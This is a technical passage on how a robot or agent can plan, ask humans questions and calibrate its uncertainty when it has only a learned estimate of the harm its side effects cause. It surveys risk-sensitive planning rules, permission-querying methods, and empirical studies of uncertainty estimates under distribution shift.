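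## How an agent acts on an uncertain penalty

Disagreement between penalty models affects an agent's behaviour only if the planner uses it. The usual planner maximises expected reward, which means subtracting the average of the possible penalties, so it makes the same plan whether the models agree or differ widely around that average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in the appendix on their planner that planning for the expected reward under a distribution over reward functions is the same as planning with the mean of that distribution.

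Suppose a robot can take a shortcut worth 10 or a safe detour worth 7. According to its posterior, the shortcut has a 1 in 17 chance of causing a side effect with a penalty of 17, and otherwise harms nothing. The penalty then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4. The shortcut's expected value is 9, so the robot takes it, just as it would if it were sure the penalty was exactly 1.

Taking the shortcut may be reasonable. If the probabilities are right, a robot that takes it once in each of seventeen unrelated houses earns an expected total of 153, while one that always detours earns 119. One reason for caution is that the probabilities may be wrong, since for unfamiliar objects they depend heavily on the prior. Another is that errors from lack of knowledge repeat. In a single house, seventeen crossings incur a total penalty of either 0 or 289, because the owner either minds the damage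 or doesn't. If each crossing instead had an independent 1 in 17 chance of harm, the mean total would still be 17, but the standard deviation would be about 16 instead of 68.

### Rules that use the spread

A cautious planner subtracts more than the mean. The simplest rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation:

penalty used = c̄ + k × s

where c̄ is the mean penalty, s is the standard deviation, and the designer chooses k. A worst-case planner subtracts the largest penalty among the samples from the posterior or the members of the ensemble:

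penalty used = max(c₁, c₂, …, c_N)

Two other rules come from finance. Value at risk at 10% is the smallest number that the penalty has at most a 10% chance of exceeding. Conditional value at risk at 10% is the average penalty over the worst 10% of the distribution. Raising that share to 100% gives the mean, and lowering it moves the result towards the worst case.

The table applies each rule to the shortcut, which the robot takes if the score is above 7. The last column assumes the uncertainty estimate is five times too small, so each possible penalty is a fifth as far from the mean.

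| Rule | Penalty used | Score of the shortcut | Score with the spread understated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 5 | 5 | 8.2 |
| Value at risk, 10% | 0 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Conditional value at risk, 10% | 10 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Worst case | 17 | −7 | 5.8 |

Value at risk is less cautious here than the mean. The chance of harm is about 6%, which is below the 10% cut-off, so the harm doesn't affect the penalty used, however severe it is. At a 5% cut-off, that penalty would jump from 0 to 17. Conditional value at risk doesn't jump this way, because it averages over the whole tail.

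The worst-case rule depends on which samples the planner draws. With 10 samples, there is a 55% chance that none contains the harmful possibility, in which case the robot takes the shortcut. With 50 samples, the chance is 5%.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, prefer value at risk to the absolute worst case because extreme reward functions that fit the demonstrations poorly can dominate the worst case. They sample whole reward functions from the posterior and compute how much the robot's policy loses under each one compared with the best policy for that reward. They then sort the losses from smallest to largest and take a high quantile, moving slightly further up the list to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 samples, the 95% quantile would be the 950th loss, but 95% confidence in the bound requires the 961st.

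That correction covers only the error from drawing a finite number of samples. If the posterior gives no weight to reward functions in which a paper sculpture matters, drawing more samples won't produce one.

The remaining rule has the robot stop or ask a person when s is above a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the robot would ask about the shortcut. Brown and Niekum propose a similar rule in which the robot requests more demonstrations until the bound on its loss falls below a chosen margin.

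### A correct ranking and a wrong decision

When the reported standard deviation is five times too small, adding one standard deviation no longer makes the robot detour. The threshold rule also fails, because the reported value of 0.8 is below the threshold of 2.

A ranking test ignores the size of the estimates, so it would not detect this problem. Setting k to 5 would fix the decision if the designer knew that the estimate was five times too small for both familiar and unfamiliar objects.

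An understated spread also makes questions look less useful. If the robot could find out the penalty before choosing, it would take the shortcut 16 times in 17 and the detour otherwise, for an average of 9.82. That is 0.82 more than it expects from taking the shortcut without asking. With the understated spread, the apparent gain is only 0.07. If interrupting a person costs 0.5, the robot with the correct spread asks and the other doesn't. (This is also why a planner that maximises expected reward can still make use of uncertainty if it considers asking as one of its options.)

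Some methods derive the multiplier from theory. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that explores while keeping its total cost under a cap. The agent considers every model of the environment whose predictions lie within β standard deviations of the mean prediction, where β plays the role of k. It computes a policy's cost under the worst of those models. It starts with policies known to be safe. When a safe policy's worst-case cost leaves room under the cap, the agent adds other policies that are close enough to that policy.

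The proof that the agent stays safe requires the true environment to be among the plausible models with high probability. As and colleagues treat the cost function as known, so they are uncertain only about how the environment responds to actions. One could build the same kind of band around a learned penalty, but the guarantee would then require the true penalty to lie inside it. If the standard deviations were five times too small, the band would be five times too narrow, and the true penalty could easily fall outside it.

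### The worst case of a step and the worst case of a path

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of planning for the worst case. One finds the worst reward function for a path as a whole:

score = minimum over samples i of (sum over steps t of the reward under wᵢ)

The other finds the worst reward function for each step separately:

score = sum over steps t of (minimum over samples i of the reward under wᵢ)

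Suppose a path crosses a rug and passes close to a lamp. One sample gives the rug a penalty of 8 and the lamp 0, and another gives the rug 0 and the lamp 8. The worst total under any single sample is 8, but adding the worst case at each step gives 16. Planning with the per-step worst case is therefore more conservative, and a robot that does so would take a detour that lowers its reward by 12 to avoid this path.

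The per-step version nevertheless did substantially better in their internal comparison, which covered the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions of Lavaland. The results are in a chart without printed values. They suggest that the small number of samples explains the difference. Per-step planning can use a different sample to capture the worst case for each terrain, whereas planning over the whole path needs a single sample that captures the worst case for every terrain at once.

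This effect can be large. In an invented example, a path crosses three unfamiliar terrains, and each sample has an independent 10% chance of treating each one as dangerous. With 20 samples, there is a 68% chance that all three terrains look dangerous in at least one sample each, but only a 2% chance that all three look dangerous in the same sample. If this explanation is right, per-step planning makes up for a poor approximation of the posterior, and its extra caution might no longer be worthwhile with a better approximation.

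### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Worst-case planning can also depend on the zero point of the reward function, which is often arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every path's reward doesn't change which path has the highest mean, but it can change which has the best worst case if the amount differs between samples.

| Option | Reward under sample 1 | Reward under sample 2 | Worst case |
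|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Path B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Path A, relative to path B | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Path B, relative to itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, a worst-case planner picks path A. Subtracting path B's reward from both paths under each sample, as in the last two rows, leaves the difference between the paths unchanged, but the planner now picks path B. The planner picks whichever option serves as the zero point unless another option is better under every sample.

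Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The first gives the starting state a reward of zero under every sample, so the robot tends to stay where it is when the samples disagree strongly. The second uses the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produced in training, so the robot falls back on similar behaviour. The third subtracts a normalising constant that reflects how much reward the other paths offer under each sample, so a path scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under every sample.

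The training reference worked best. The paper attributes this to the similarity between the training and test maps, since the robot could usually find a test path much like one available in training. It predicts that the best choice will depend on the situation, because a house with a completely different layout might have no path that resembles one from training.

A side-effect penalty avoids part of this problem because zero has a fixed meaning, which is that the agent caused no side effect. If the task reward is known, it is also the same under every sample. But a penalty model trained only on comparisons learns differences between outcomes, so its zero point can be arbitrary too. One could set the zero point by taking an outcome that people have approved, such as crossing bare floor, and subtracting each model's prediction for it from all of that model's predictions. Doing nothing is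 a less reliable reference, since a robot that stops in a doorway or on a road can cause harm.

### Asking which side effects are allowed

A robot that can ask about side effects has to choose its questions, since people won't answer one for every object in the house. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh study a robot that has to turn off a switch in an office. The fastest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. The robot could instead open a door, after either moving a box or walking around the boxes.

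Each feature of the office is free (the robot may change it), locked (the robot may not change it) or unknown. The robot treats unknown features as locked until a person gives permission. This rule is extremely cautious and requires no probabilities or estimate of the size of the harm.

The robot first works out which features it might need to ask about. A feature is relevant if the best plan would change it under at least one combination of the person's answers. The carpet, one door and two of the boxes are relevant. A third box and a second door are not, because no optimal plan changes them, whatever the person permits.

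The robot then chooses a question by minimax regret. The regret of a question is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different one, and the robot picks the question whose largest possible regret is smallest. For example, suppose the robot can ask about one feature, and that the carpet route is worth 10, the door route 7, and a route that changes nothing 2.

| Question | Worst case for that question | Result | Result of the other question | Regret |
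|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I dirty the carpet? | Carpet locked, door free | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| May I open the door? | Carpet free, door locked | 2 | 10 | 8 |

The robot asks about the carpet. If the answer is no, it takes the route that changes nothing, because it still has no permission to open the door.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm found the same minimax-regret questions as a brute-force search in less time. A greedy method often did as well when the robot could ask about only a few features. It fell behind as the number grew, until the robot could ask about nearly everything and all the methods found good questions. The largest advantage came with four questions and ten relevant carpets.

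These results measure the quality of the questions. The robot's safety depends on the rule about unknown features and on a complete list of features. The robot won't disturb a carpet listed as "unknown" until someone gives permission. The rule doesn't cover a laptop missing from the list, so nothing makes the planner avoid it or ask about it.

### Choosing the most informative question

An agent with a posterior over rewards can instead ask the designer questions to reduce its uncertainty. In active inverse reward design, developed by Mindermann and colleagues, the agent shows the designer a small set of reward functions, and she picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. The agent then updates its posterior, treating her choice as evidence just as ordinary inverse reward design treats a written reward. It chooses each set to maximise the expected information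 gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the true reward.

Asking Alice to compare two bad options can be more useful than asking her to pick the best option overall. In the flight-booking example, every reward that leads to the $7 nonstop looks equally good, whatever it implies about red-eyes. To learn about red-eyes, the assistant could offer one reward that makes it book a red-eye and another that makes it book a daytime flight costing $2 more. If Alice prefers the second, she would pay at least $2 to avoid a red-eye, even if she wouldn't choose either flight from the full list.

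The questions are still about behaviour in the training environment, so they can't resolve the uncertainty about lava if the training map has none. The agent needs a way to ask about situations outside that environment.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that generates such situations. ReQueST learns a model of the environment, uses it to produce imagined behaviour, has a person label that behaviour with rewards, and trains an ensemble of reward models on the labels. Because the behaviour is imagined, the robot doesn't have to break a vase for the person to label that outcome.

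ReQueST selects behaviour for a person to label if the ensemble disagrees about it, if its predicted reward is very high or very low, or if it is unlike what the person has already labelled. Because the models agreed that there was no harm in the case of the paper sculpture, searching for disagreement would not find a path that crushes it, but searching for high predicted reward might, if the path is short. The environment model would also have to generate something like a paper sculpture, which is doubtful if its training data contained none. ReQueST models complete rewards, so it would still need to be tested on side-effect penalties.

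### Spending questions where the model was wrong

Anand and Saisubramanian's robot learns a side-effect penalty by asking a person about states, which it chooses using the penalty model's past errors instead of a posterior or an ensemble. The robot groups states with similar features into clusters and asks about a batch of states in each round. It then compares the person's answers with what the model predicted before that round. Clusters with larger discrepancies get more questions in the next round, and every cluster gets at least one.

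The robot also chooses the format of the question, based on how informative each format has been, how likely the person is to answer in that format, and how much effort the answer requires. A bonus for rarely used formats keeps the robot from settling on one too early.

Anand and Saisubramanian report that, in four simulated domains, their method incurred side-effect penalties similar to or lower than those of other query methods, including a version of the same approach that picked states at random. The robot gave up little task performance. In a box-pushing domain, where it could avoid harm by wrapping the box first, the average cost of finishing was 46 with the learned penalty, 45 with the true penalty and 40 when the robot ignored side effects. Answers to the robot's queries came from a simulated person in most domains and from recorded human play in an Atari game, and the method assumes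 that every answer is accurate.

Past errors reveal only the kinds of harm the robot has already asked about. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 states that look like bare floor to the model, but three contain a laptop. If the first answers confirm that the floor is safe, the discrepancy is zero and the cluster gets one question per round. After 20 rounds, there is about a 6% chance that the robot has asked about a laptop state.

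Even if the agent happened to ask about a laptop, the answer would not help much, because this model can't distinguish a laptop from bare floor. The model could treat the one "severe harm" label as noise or raise the predicted penalty for all bare floor, but it couldn't learn a separate penalty for laptops.

### When caution blocks the task

The main objection to all these rules is that unfamiliar things are often harmless, or even good, like the pot of gold in the second section. The more new objects there are, the more reward the robot loses by avoiding them. Suppose a path in a new house passes ten harmless objects, and the robot gives each a mean penalty of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. If it adds one standard deviation per object, the total penalty is 15, and it rejects the path if the reward is less than that. If it treats the errors as independent and adds one standard deviation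 of the total instead, the penalty is 8.2, still far above the true penalty of 0.

Extreme caution can also keep the robot from doing its task. In the carpet experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept two edges of the grid free of carpets, so a safe route always existed. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drop this assumption. Staying put would then be safe but useless, so they require the robot to reach its goal. The robot keeps asking the person questions until it finds a permitted route or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the person.

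The order in which the robot asks for permission affects how many questions it needs. Suppose two routes to the switch share a doorway, and one then crosses a rug while the other requires moving a box. The chance of permission is 50% for the doorway and 60% each for the rug and the box. The robot needs 2.24 questions on average if it starts with the rug or the box, where permission is more likely. It needs 1.7 if it starts with the doorway, because a refusal there rules out both routes.

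Zhang and colleagues score each question by its expected progress towards both possible conclusions. One part of the score is the chance of permission times the share of obstacles that permission would clear. An obstacle is a smallest set of features that would block every route if all of them were locked: here, the door alone, or the rug and box together. The other part is the chance of refusal times the share of routes that refusal would rule out. For the door, this gives

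0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75

and for the rug or the box it gives

0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5

so the robot starts with the door. On six-by-six grids with 10 to 14 carpets, this score and a slightly more expensive one needed nearly as few questions as the optimal strategy. Computing the optimal strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, much longer than either score.

Asking works only if someone is available to answer. When nobody is, the robot can accept some risk and try to keep it small. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, argue that in a cluttered home, demonstrations leave so many constraints possible that no plan may satisfy them all. Their planner can therefore enter regions that might be unsafe. It either looks for the plan with the highest probability of being safe or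 minimises

cost of the plan / probability that the plan is safe

For example, a path with a cost of 4 and a 50% chance of being safe scores 8, one with a cost of 6 and a 90% chance scores 6.7, and a certainly safe path with a cost of 12 scores 12. The planner chooses the second path, although a safer one exists. As the robot moves, it updates its beliefs about the constraints and replans.

In a simulated test, a quadrotor carrying a load of uncertain weight had to fly past an obstacle of uncertain size, and no plan could satisfy every possible constraint within the time limit. Chou and colleagues' planner averaged 0.54 violations. A planner that enforced as many sampled constraints as it could averaged 1.30, and an optimistic one that avoided only what was certainly unsafe averaged 9.10. In a maze, where the aim was to minimise control effort, Chou and colleagues' planner used an average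 of 1.28, compared with 6.29 for one that allowed only guaranteed-safe paths.

These are strong replies to the objection when the beliefs are accurate. In both tests, Chou and colleagues drew the true constraints uniformly from the planner's set of possible constraints, so the beliefs were correct by construction. In a third test, however, a robot arm hit a box that was missing from its model. No single obstacle could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so the arm added a second obstacle to the model and finished the task.

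A side-effect penalty makes this kind of recovery harder. The arm could detect its collision with the box, and the collision did little damage. A robot that crushes the paper sculpture may detect no unusual force, and its sensors don't show that the owner minds. Someone may tell it later, but the sculpture will already be damaged.

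## Measured calibration on unfamiliar inputs

In two of Chou and colleagues' tests, the planner's beliefs were accurate by construction. A penalty model's uncertainty estimates have no such guarantee in a new house, so experiments are needed to show how far to trust them. These experiments usually train a model on one set of inputs, test it on altered or different inputs, and compare its estimated uncertainty with its actual errors. Most use image classifiers, so they are indirect evidence about side-effect penalties.

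### Seven methods under increasing shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared seven ways of getting probabilities from a neural network classifier:

- the network's own output
- the same output after temperature scaling, which divides the scores by one number fitted on held-out data
- dropout
- an ensemble of ten networks trained from different random starting weights
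- variational inference over the weights
- dropout in the last layer only
- variational inference in the last layer only

The researchers applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, to photographs, each at five strengths. For a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values. They also tested inputs that belonged to none of the model's classes, such as letters shown to a digit classifier and newsgroup posts on topics left out of training. They assessed scale by measuring calibration error, and ranking by checking whether accuracy was higher where confidence was higher.

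Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the shift grew. Good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually mean good calibration on shifted data.

Temperature scaling can fail on unfamiliar inputs because it divides a classifier's scores by a number fitted to familiar ones. Suppose a classifier scores "harmless" 4 points above "harmful" on some clean images. That gap gives a probability of 98%, but such predictions are right only 88% of the time. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers the probability to 88%. If the camera then fogs up and these predictions are right 60% of the time while the score gap stays at 4, the model still gives 88%, because the divisor was fitted to clean images. In the photograph tests, temperature scaling worked well for small shifts and much less well for large ones. On the advertising data, its Brier score (the average squared difference between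 the predicted probabilities and the outcome) was worse under shift than with no correction.

Ensembles did best overall, though on photographs their lead in calibration appeared mainly at larger shifts. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the filters in a single network did not improve its results under medium or strong corruption, so the benefit did not come simply from having more parameters. Variational inference, however, did best on handwritten digits, though it was hard to train on larger problems. Dropout also had a better Brier score than ensembles on the advertising data once more than 60% of the categorical values were random.

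Ensembles performed best but were still unreliable. Most methods gave high-confidence predictions for letters that the digit classifier had never seen. On the newsgroup posts, only ensembles were consistently less certain about topics omitted from training than about familiar ones.

On shifted photographs, both last-layer methods did worse than the plain network. This matters for learned rewards because Brown and colleagues' Bayesian REX also puts its posterior on the last layer alone. The result doesn't transfer directly, since Bayesian REX samples its posterior more thoroughly than either method and predicts rewards instead of classes. But it is still a reason to test a last-layer posterior on new objects before relying on it.

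A corrupted photograph of a dog still has "dog" as its correct label, but the robot's harder problem is judging an object whose harm nobody has labelled. The letters and the omitted newsgroup topics are closer to that problem. However, none of the model's classes is correct for them, so they can test only whether the model becomes less certain, not whether it predicts the right amount of harm.

### Why more labels from the old house may not help

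Calibration gets worse under shift partly because the spread of a set of models reflects only some sources of error. *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (Sloman, Caprio and Kaski, 2026) proves a bound that separates three sources: too little data, a model that can't represent the truth, and a difference between the training and test distributions. The paper measures error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes".

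As an invented example, suppose a model gives a 5% chance that a certain kind of contact causes harm.

| Probability of harm | Value | Distance from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 5% | |
| Best model of the same type, with unlimited data | 7% | 2 points (too little data) |
| True rate in the training house | 10% | 3 points (limits of the model) |
| True rate in the new house | 50% | 40 points (distribution shift) |

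The total error is 45 points, and more labels from the old house could remove only 2 of them. Disagreement among ensemble members that share a design and a training set mostly reflects those 2 points. The bound also includes a margin for how much new houses differ from one another. The bound is theoretical, and its terms depend on the true distribution in the new house, which the robot doesn't have.

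### When the exact posterior does worse

Dropout and ensembles are rough approximations of a posterior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that a closer approximation can handle shift much worse than ordinary training, which finds a single set of weights that fits the data while keeping the weights small. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approximates a network's posterior closely but takes hours on eight processors even for small networks.

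On ordinary test photographs, the Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the single network. But on heavily pixelated photographs, it was right 44% of the time, while the single network was right 69% of the time. On handwritten digits corrupted with fog and brightness changes, one version of the Bayesian network was no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

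The cause is easiest to see in the corner pixels of the digit images, which are black in every training example. A black pixel has the value 0, so the weights attached to it never affect a training prediction, and the data provide no evidence about them. Izmailov and colleagues prove that if the prior treats such a weight as independent of the others, the weight's posterior is exactly its prior, so every posterior sample contains a random value for it. If fog lightens the corner of a new image, the network multiplies the pixel's new value by these random weights and passes the result to the next layer. Ordinary training drives the same weights to 0, so the corner doesn't affect the trained network's predictions.

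The same retained prior gave a useful warning about lava earlier, where the variance of the unseen lava weight stayed at 1, but that model was linear in its weights. Izmailov and colleagues note that in a linear model, the prediction averaged over the posterior is usually the same as the prediction from the single best set of weights. The random weights cancel out in the average and affect only the spread, but in a network with rectified linear units they don't cancel.

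Suppose a unit's output is the predicted penalty. The familiar inputs contribute 1 to the output, and a sensor that always read 0 in training now reads 10. The sensor's weight w still has its prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. A linear unit outputs 1 + 10w, and a rectified unit outputs the larger of that value and 0.

| Model | Average penalty | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear unit, w keeps its prior | 1 | 10 |
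| Rectified unit, w keeps its prior | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| Rectified unit, ordinary training sets w to 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the reading comes from dust on the sensor and the true penalty is still 1, ordinary training gives the right answer and the posterior average is too high. If the reading comes from lava and the true penalty is 50, all three averages are far too low, but the two models that keep the prior also have a large standard deviation. With the rectified unit, a planner that adds one standard deviation to the average would use a penalty of 10.7, and one that adds two would use 17. Both are far below 50, but either might be enough to make the robot take another route. With ordinary training, the planner would use a penalty of 1 no matter how many standard deviations it added.

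A cautious planner can use the retained variance as a warning, but the same variance makes predictions worse on average. Which effect matters more depends on how often a newly active input indicates danger rather than something harmless, such as dust.

### Sensors that always agree, and a repair that removes the warning

The problem extends beyond inputs that are always 0. Izmailov and colleagues show that it arises whenever the training inputs obey a fixed linear relation

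c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₘxₘ = c₀

When a linear combination of the inputs is constant throughout training and the prior is Gaussian, the matching combination of first-layer weights and bias keeps its prior distribution. For example, Lavaland's two terrain sensors always agreed in training, so x₁ − x₂ was always 0, and the data left the difference between their weights undetermined. In the linear version, this uncertainty gave a useful warning when the sensors disagreed on the test map. In a Bayesian neural network, the same disagreement could also distort the average prediction.

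The theory also helps explain which corruptions do the most damage. The Bayesian networks did badly on random noise, which breaks linear relations between pixels, but were competitive on rotated or shifted digits, where those relations tend to be preserved. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise only in directions in which the training images barely varied, the Bayesian network's performance deteriorated, while the single network was almost unaffected.

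An ensemble of ordinary networks avoids the problem because training drives the undetermined weights towards 0 in each member. That makes the average robust, but it can make all the members ignore a lava sensor that was never active in training. The weights shrink mainly because of a training term that keeps them small. Without that term, the undetermined weights stay at their random starting values, so the members could disagree about lava. That disagreement is a useful warning, and a designer might remove it by changing the term for an unrelated reason.

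Izmailov and colleagues repaired the Bayesian network with a different prior. Along each direction in the input space, the prior variance of the first-layer weights is

α × (variance of the training inputs in that direction) + ε

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. The new prior made the Bayesian networks much more accurate under shift and often competitive with ensembles.

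In a penalty model, this repair can make the uncertainty estimate too low for hazards absent from training. A lava indicator that was always off has zero variance in training, so its weight gets a prior variance of only ε. If ε is 0.0001, a linear model with this prior gives a variance of 0.0001 for lava, compared with 0.01 for dirt in the earlier example. Using this prior amounts to assuming that a direction without data is irrelevant, which is sensible for dead pixels in digit images but wrong for a danger signal that was never on in training.

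The main experiments measured accuracy at predicting digits and objects, so they test neither the ranking nor the scale of the uncertainty. They show that a faithful posterior can make the average prediction worse, but not whether its variance would have been high for the predictions that got worse.

### Epinets on harder photographs

Lu and colleagues tested their epinet on image classification, using four large networks of increasing depth as the base. They compared it with the base networks alone and with ensembles of up to 30 of the smallest network. They used calibration error to test scale, and they also tested the detection of unfamiliar images.

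The test set ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because they fool a particular classifier. The epinet identified fewer than 10% of them correctly. The models' average confidence was between 34% and 42%, which Lu and colleagues consider reasonable for such images but is still more than 20 points above the accuracy. Wrong answers with over 95% confidence made up less than 5% of the total for every model.

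ImageNet-O, which comes from the same source, contains photographs of things outside the classifier's 1,000 classes. A useful model would be less confident about these than about familiar images, but the base networks and the ensembles were on average more confident about them. The epinet did slightly better, but its score for telling the two groups apart was not much above chance.

The models did better on corrupted versions of ordinary photographs. Their confidence fell steadily as the corruption got stronger, although none of them had trained on such corruptions. A penalty model might similarly become more uncertain when the camera lens is dirty, but not when a new kind of object appears. A dirty lens degrades every input, whereas a new object can be clearly visible and share features with something familiar.

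The epinet was much better at predicting the labels of ten images jointly, the kind of prediction in the earlier two-laptop example, but this doesn't fix the overconfidence about a single unfamiliar object.

Ensembles did much worse in Lu and colleagues' tests than in Ovadia and colleagues' comparison. On the corrupted photographs, the ensembles' calibration error grew with the number of networks. This may be partly because averaging makes an ensemble too cautious. When the networks disagree, the highest average probability falls, but the majority may still be right more often than that probability implies. Consistent with this, making the predictions more extreme reduced the calibration error of ensembles with more than three networks.

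The test images also put the ensembles at a disadvantage, because ImageNet-A contains images chosen to fool the type of network the ensembles were made of, so all the members tended to fail together. Lu and colleagues compared models by total size, which favours a single deeper network over many copies of a small one. The results therefore don't overturn the earlier finding, but they show that it depends on the images, the measure and the models the ensembles are compared with.

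### Detecting unfamiliar images in a newer benchmark

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested a wider set of methods with a common software package. One task was to separate ImageNet photographs from images of textures and of wild plants and animals. For each method, they trained a ResNet-50 classifier, computed its epistemic uncertainty for every image, and measured the mean AUROC over three runs. The AUROC depends only on how the uncertainties rank the images.

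Deep ensembles clearly beat the single network, as did several other methods, including CreRL, which represents uncertainty as a set of plausible probability distributions. Evidential networks were among the worst.

Ensembles had less of an advantage on familiar images. In a second task, where the classifier could decline to answer when it was most uncertain, the single network was highly competitive. This suggests that the extra networks are most useful on unfamiliar inputs, which is where a penalty model needs them. But flagging harmless novel inputs also raises the AUROC, and a high AUROC doesn't show that the uncertainty estimates are the right size.

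A third task was choosing which examples to label, which resembles a robot's choice of which objects to ask about. Starting from 1,000 labelled examples, each method selected 1,000 more to label in each round. On two tabular data sets, no method beat a plain network that selected the examples whose two most probable classes were closest in probability. Most didn't beat a plain network trained on randomly chosen examples. Total uncertainty worked better than epistemic uncertainty alone. On small photographs, ensembles performed best, mainly because they were better predictors to begin with.

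These results weaken the assumption that epistemic uncertainty always identifies the best question to ask. They are less informative about new kinds of objects, because the examples available for labelling came from the same source as the test examples. A robot also couldn't ask its owner a thousand questions per round.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty in one pass through one network. An ordinary classifier outputs a probability of harm, while an evidential one outputs the parameters of a distribution over that probability. With two classes, this is a Beta distribution, whose parameters work like the counts of safe and unsafe examples in Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues' constraint method. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both have a mean of 0.5, but the first represents no evidence and the second represents 98 observations split evenly.

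The difficulty is that the training labels show whether harm occurred and not how much evidence the network should report. One common training objective draws a probability p from the distribution and minimises the expected squared difference between p and the label, which equals

(label − mean)² + variance

Suppose an action causes harm half the time. Beta(1, 1) gives an expected loss of 0.333, and Beta(50, 50) gives 0.252. The second has the lower loss whether the network has seen two examples or two thousand, and reporting more evidence would lower it further. Designers usually add a term that reduces the evidence, but the reported amount then depends partly on that term's weight. No label constrains the evidence for an unfamiliar object, so the network extrapolates it like any other output.

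This calculation is one reason for doubt, but it doesn't cover every evidential method. PostNet, one of the two evidential methods in the benchmark, bases its evidence on an estimate of how dense the training data are around an input, and it also did poorly. Hofman and colleagues take the results as support for earlier critiques of how faithfully evidential networks represent epistemic uncertainty. Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote the benchmark and one of those critiques.

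Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues' network compares each new trajectory with the demonstrations, so the poor image results don't show that their method would fail. But those results do suggest testing whether the network outputs less evidence for trajectories unlike any demonstration.

### A robot model that ranks its errors well but understates them

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) separates ranking from scale most clearly. It examines RWM-U, a system that trains a four-legged robot's policy inside a learned simulator. Five models predict the robot's next state, and RWM-U subtracts their disagreement from the reward to keep the policy in situations where the simulator is accurate. This penalty reflects uncertainty about the next state and does not estimate harm.

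Disagreement ranked the errors well. Across points from simulated runs of up to 100 steps with the released version of the system, Singh found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the size of the disagreement and the size of the error. Errors tend to grow over a run, so even a count of the steps would rank them fairly well, but disagreement did significantly better from 8 steps onward. It also beat the step count in models that Singh trained himself and tested on recordings withheld from training.

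The disagreement was far too small. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an interval of one standard deviation on either side of the prediction should contain the true value 68% of the time. After 100 steps, the intervals contained it only 4.6% of the time. The disagreement would have to be about 31 times larger to reach 68%.

Much of the shortfall comes from how RWM-U runs the simulation. After each step, it averages the five models' predictions and gives every model that average as its next input. Because the models start each step from the same simulated history, their disagreement reflects the uncertainty of one step, not the uncertainty accumulated over a hundred. If each model continues from its own predictions, the differences between them can build up.

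| Ensemble | How it continues a run | True values inside the interval at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Released system, shared trunk | From the average prediction | 4.6% |
| Released system, shared trunk | Each model from its own prediction | 33% |
| Singh's five models, shared trunk | Each model from its own prediction | 42% |
| Singh's three independent models | Each model from its own prediction | 48% |

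Each row uses 20 separate trajectories. The last two rows come from recordings withheld from training, but nobody documented which data the released system was trained on, so its figures may be partly in-sample. Coverage was 60% with five independent models and 46% with five that shared a trunk, but that comparison used only four trajectories. The independent ensemble also had 3.5 times as many parameters. When Singh matched the ensembles for size, the remaining gain was too small to confirm with the test.

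A side-effect penalty usually scores one state and action at a time, so single-step errors are the closer comparison. The released system understated these errors too, and its intervals contained the true value 16% of the time. In Singh's own models, again on four trajectories, the squared error after one step was 7.6 times what the disagreement implied when the models shared a trunk, and 2.6 times when they were trained independently. Measured as a standard deviation, the disagreement was too small by a factor of about 2.8 with the shared trunk and 1.6 with independent training.

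If a robot plans by simulating future states and scoring them with a learned penalty, the simulator's errors after many steps also matter. The simulator might predict that the robot will pass half a metre from a lamp when it will knock the lamp over. The penalty model would then accurately score the wrong state. Rescaling the disagreement separately for each number of steps partly helped.

Singh also found that RWM-U's other uncertainty estimate had collapsed. Each model predicts a variance for its own output, but the training code minimises the squared error between a random draw from the predicted distribution and the true value. As with the evidential objective, the expected loss is the squared error of the mean plus the variance, so training pushes the variance towards 0 however noisy the data are. RWM-U doesn't use this estimate in its reward. A designer who used it for a penalty would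 get very low uncertainty estimates, regardless of how much the robot had learned about the object in front of it.

The study is careful but narrow. Singh, an independent researcher, fixed many of his decision rules before seeing the data and checked that his version of the model reproduced the original's gradients exactly. He used a single data set from one robot walking with one gait on flat ground. He trained no policy, so the effect of the understated uncertainty on a policy is unknown. The recordings differed mainly in the commanded speed and direction. The correlation of 0.90 therefore shows that disagreement can be used to rank errors as a simulation drifts from reality, but the robot never encountered a new surface or an object that someone might not want broken.

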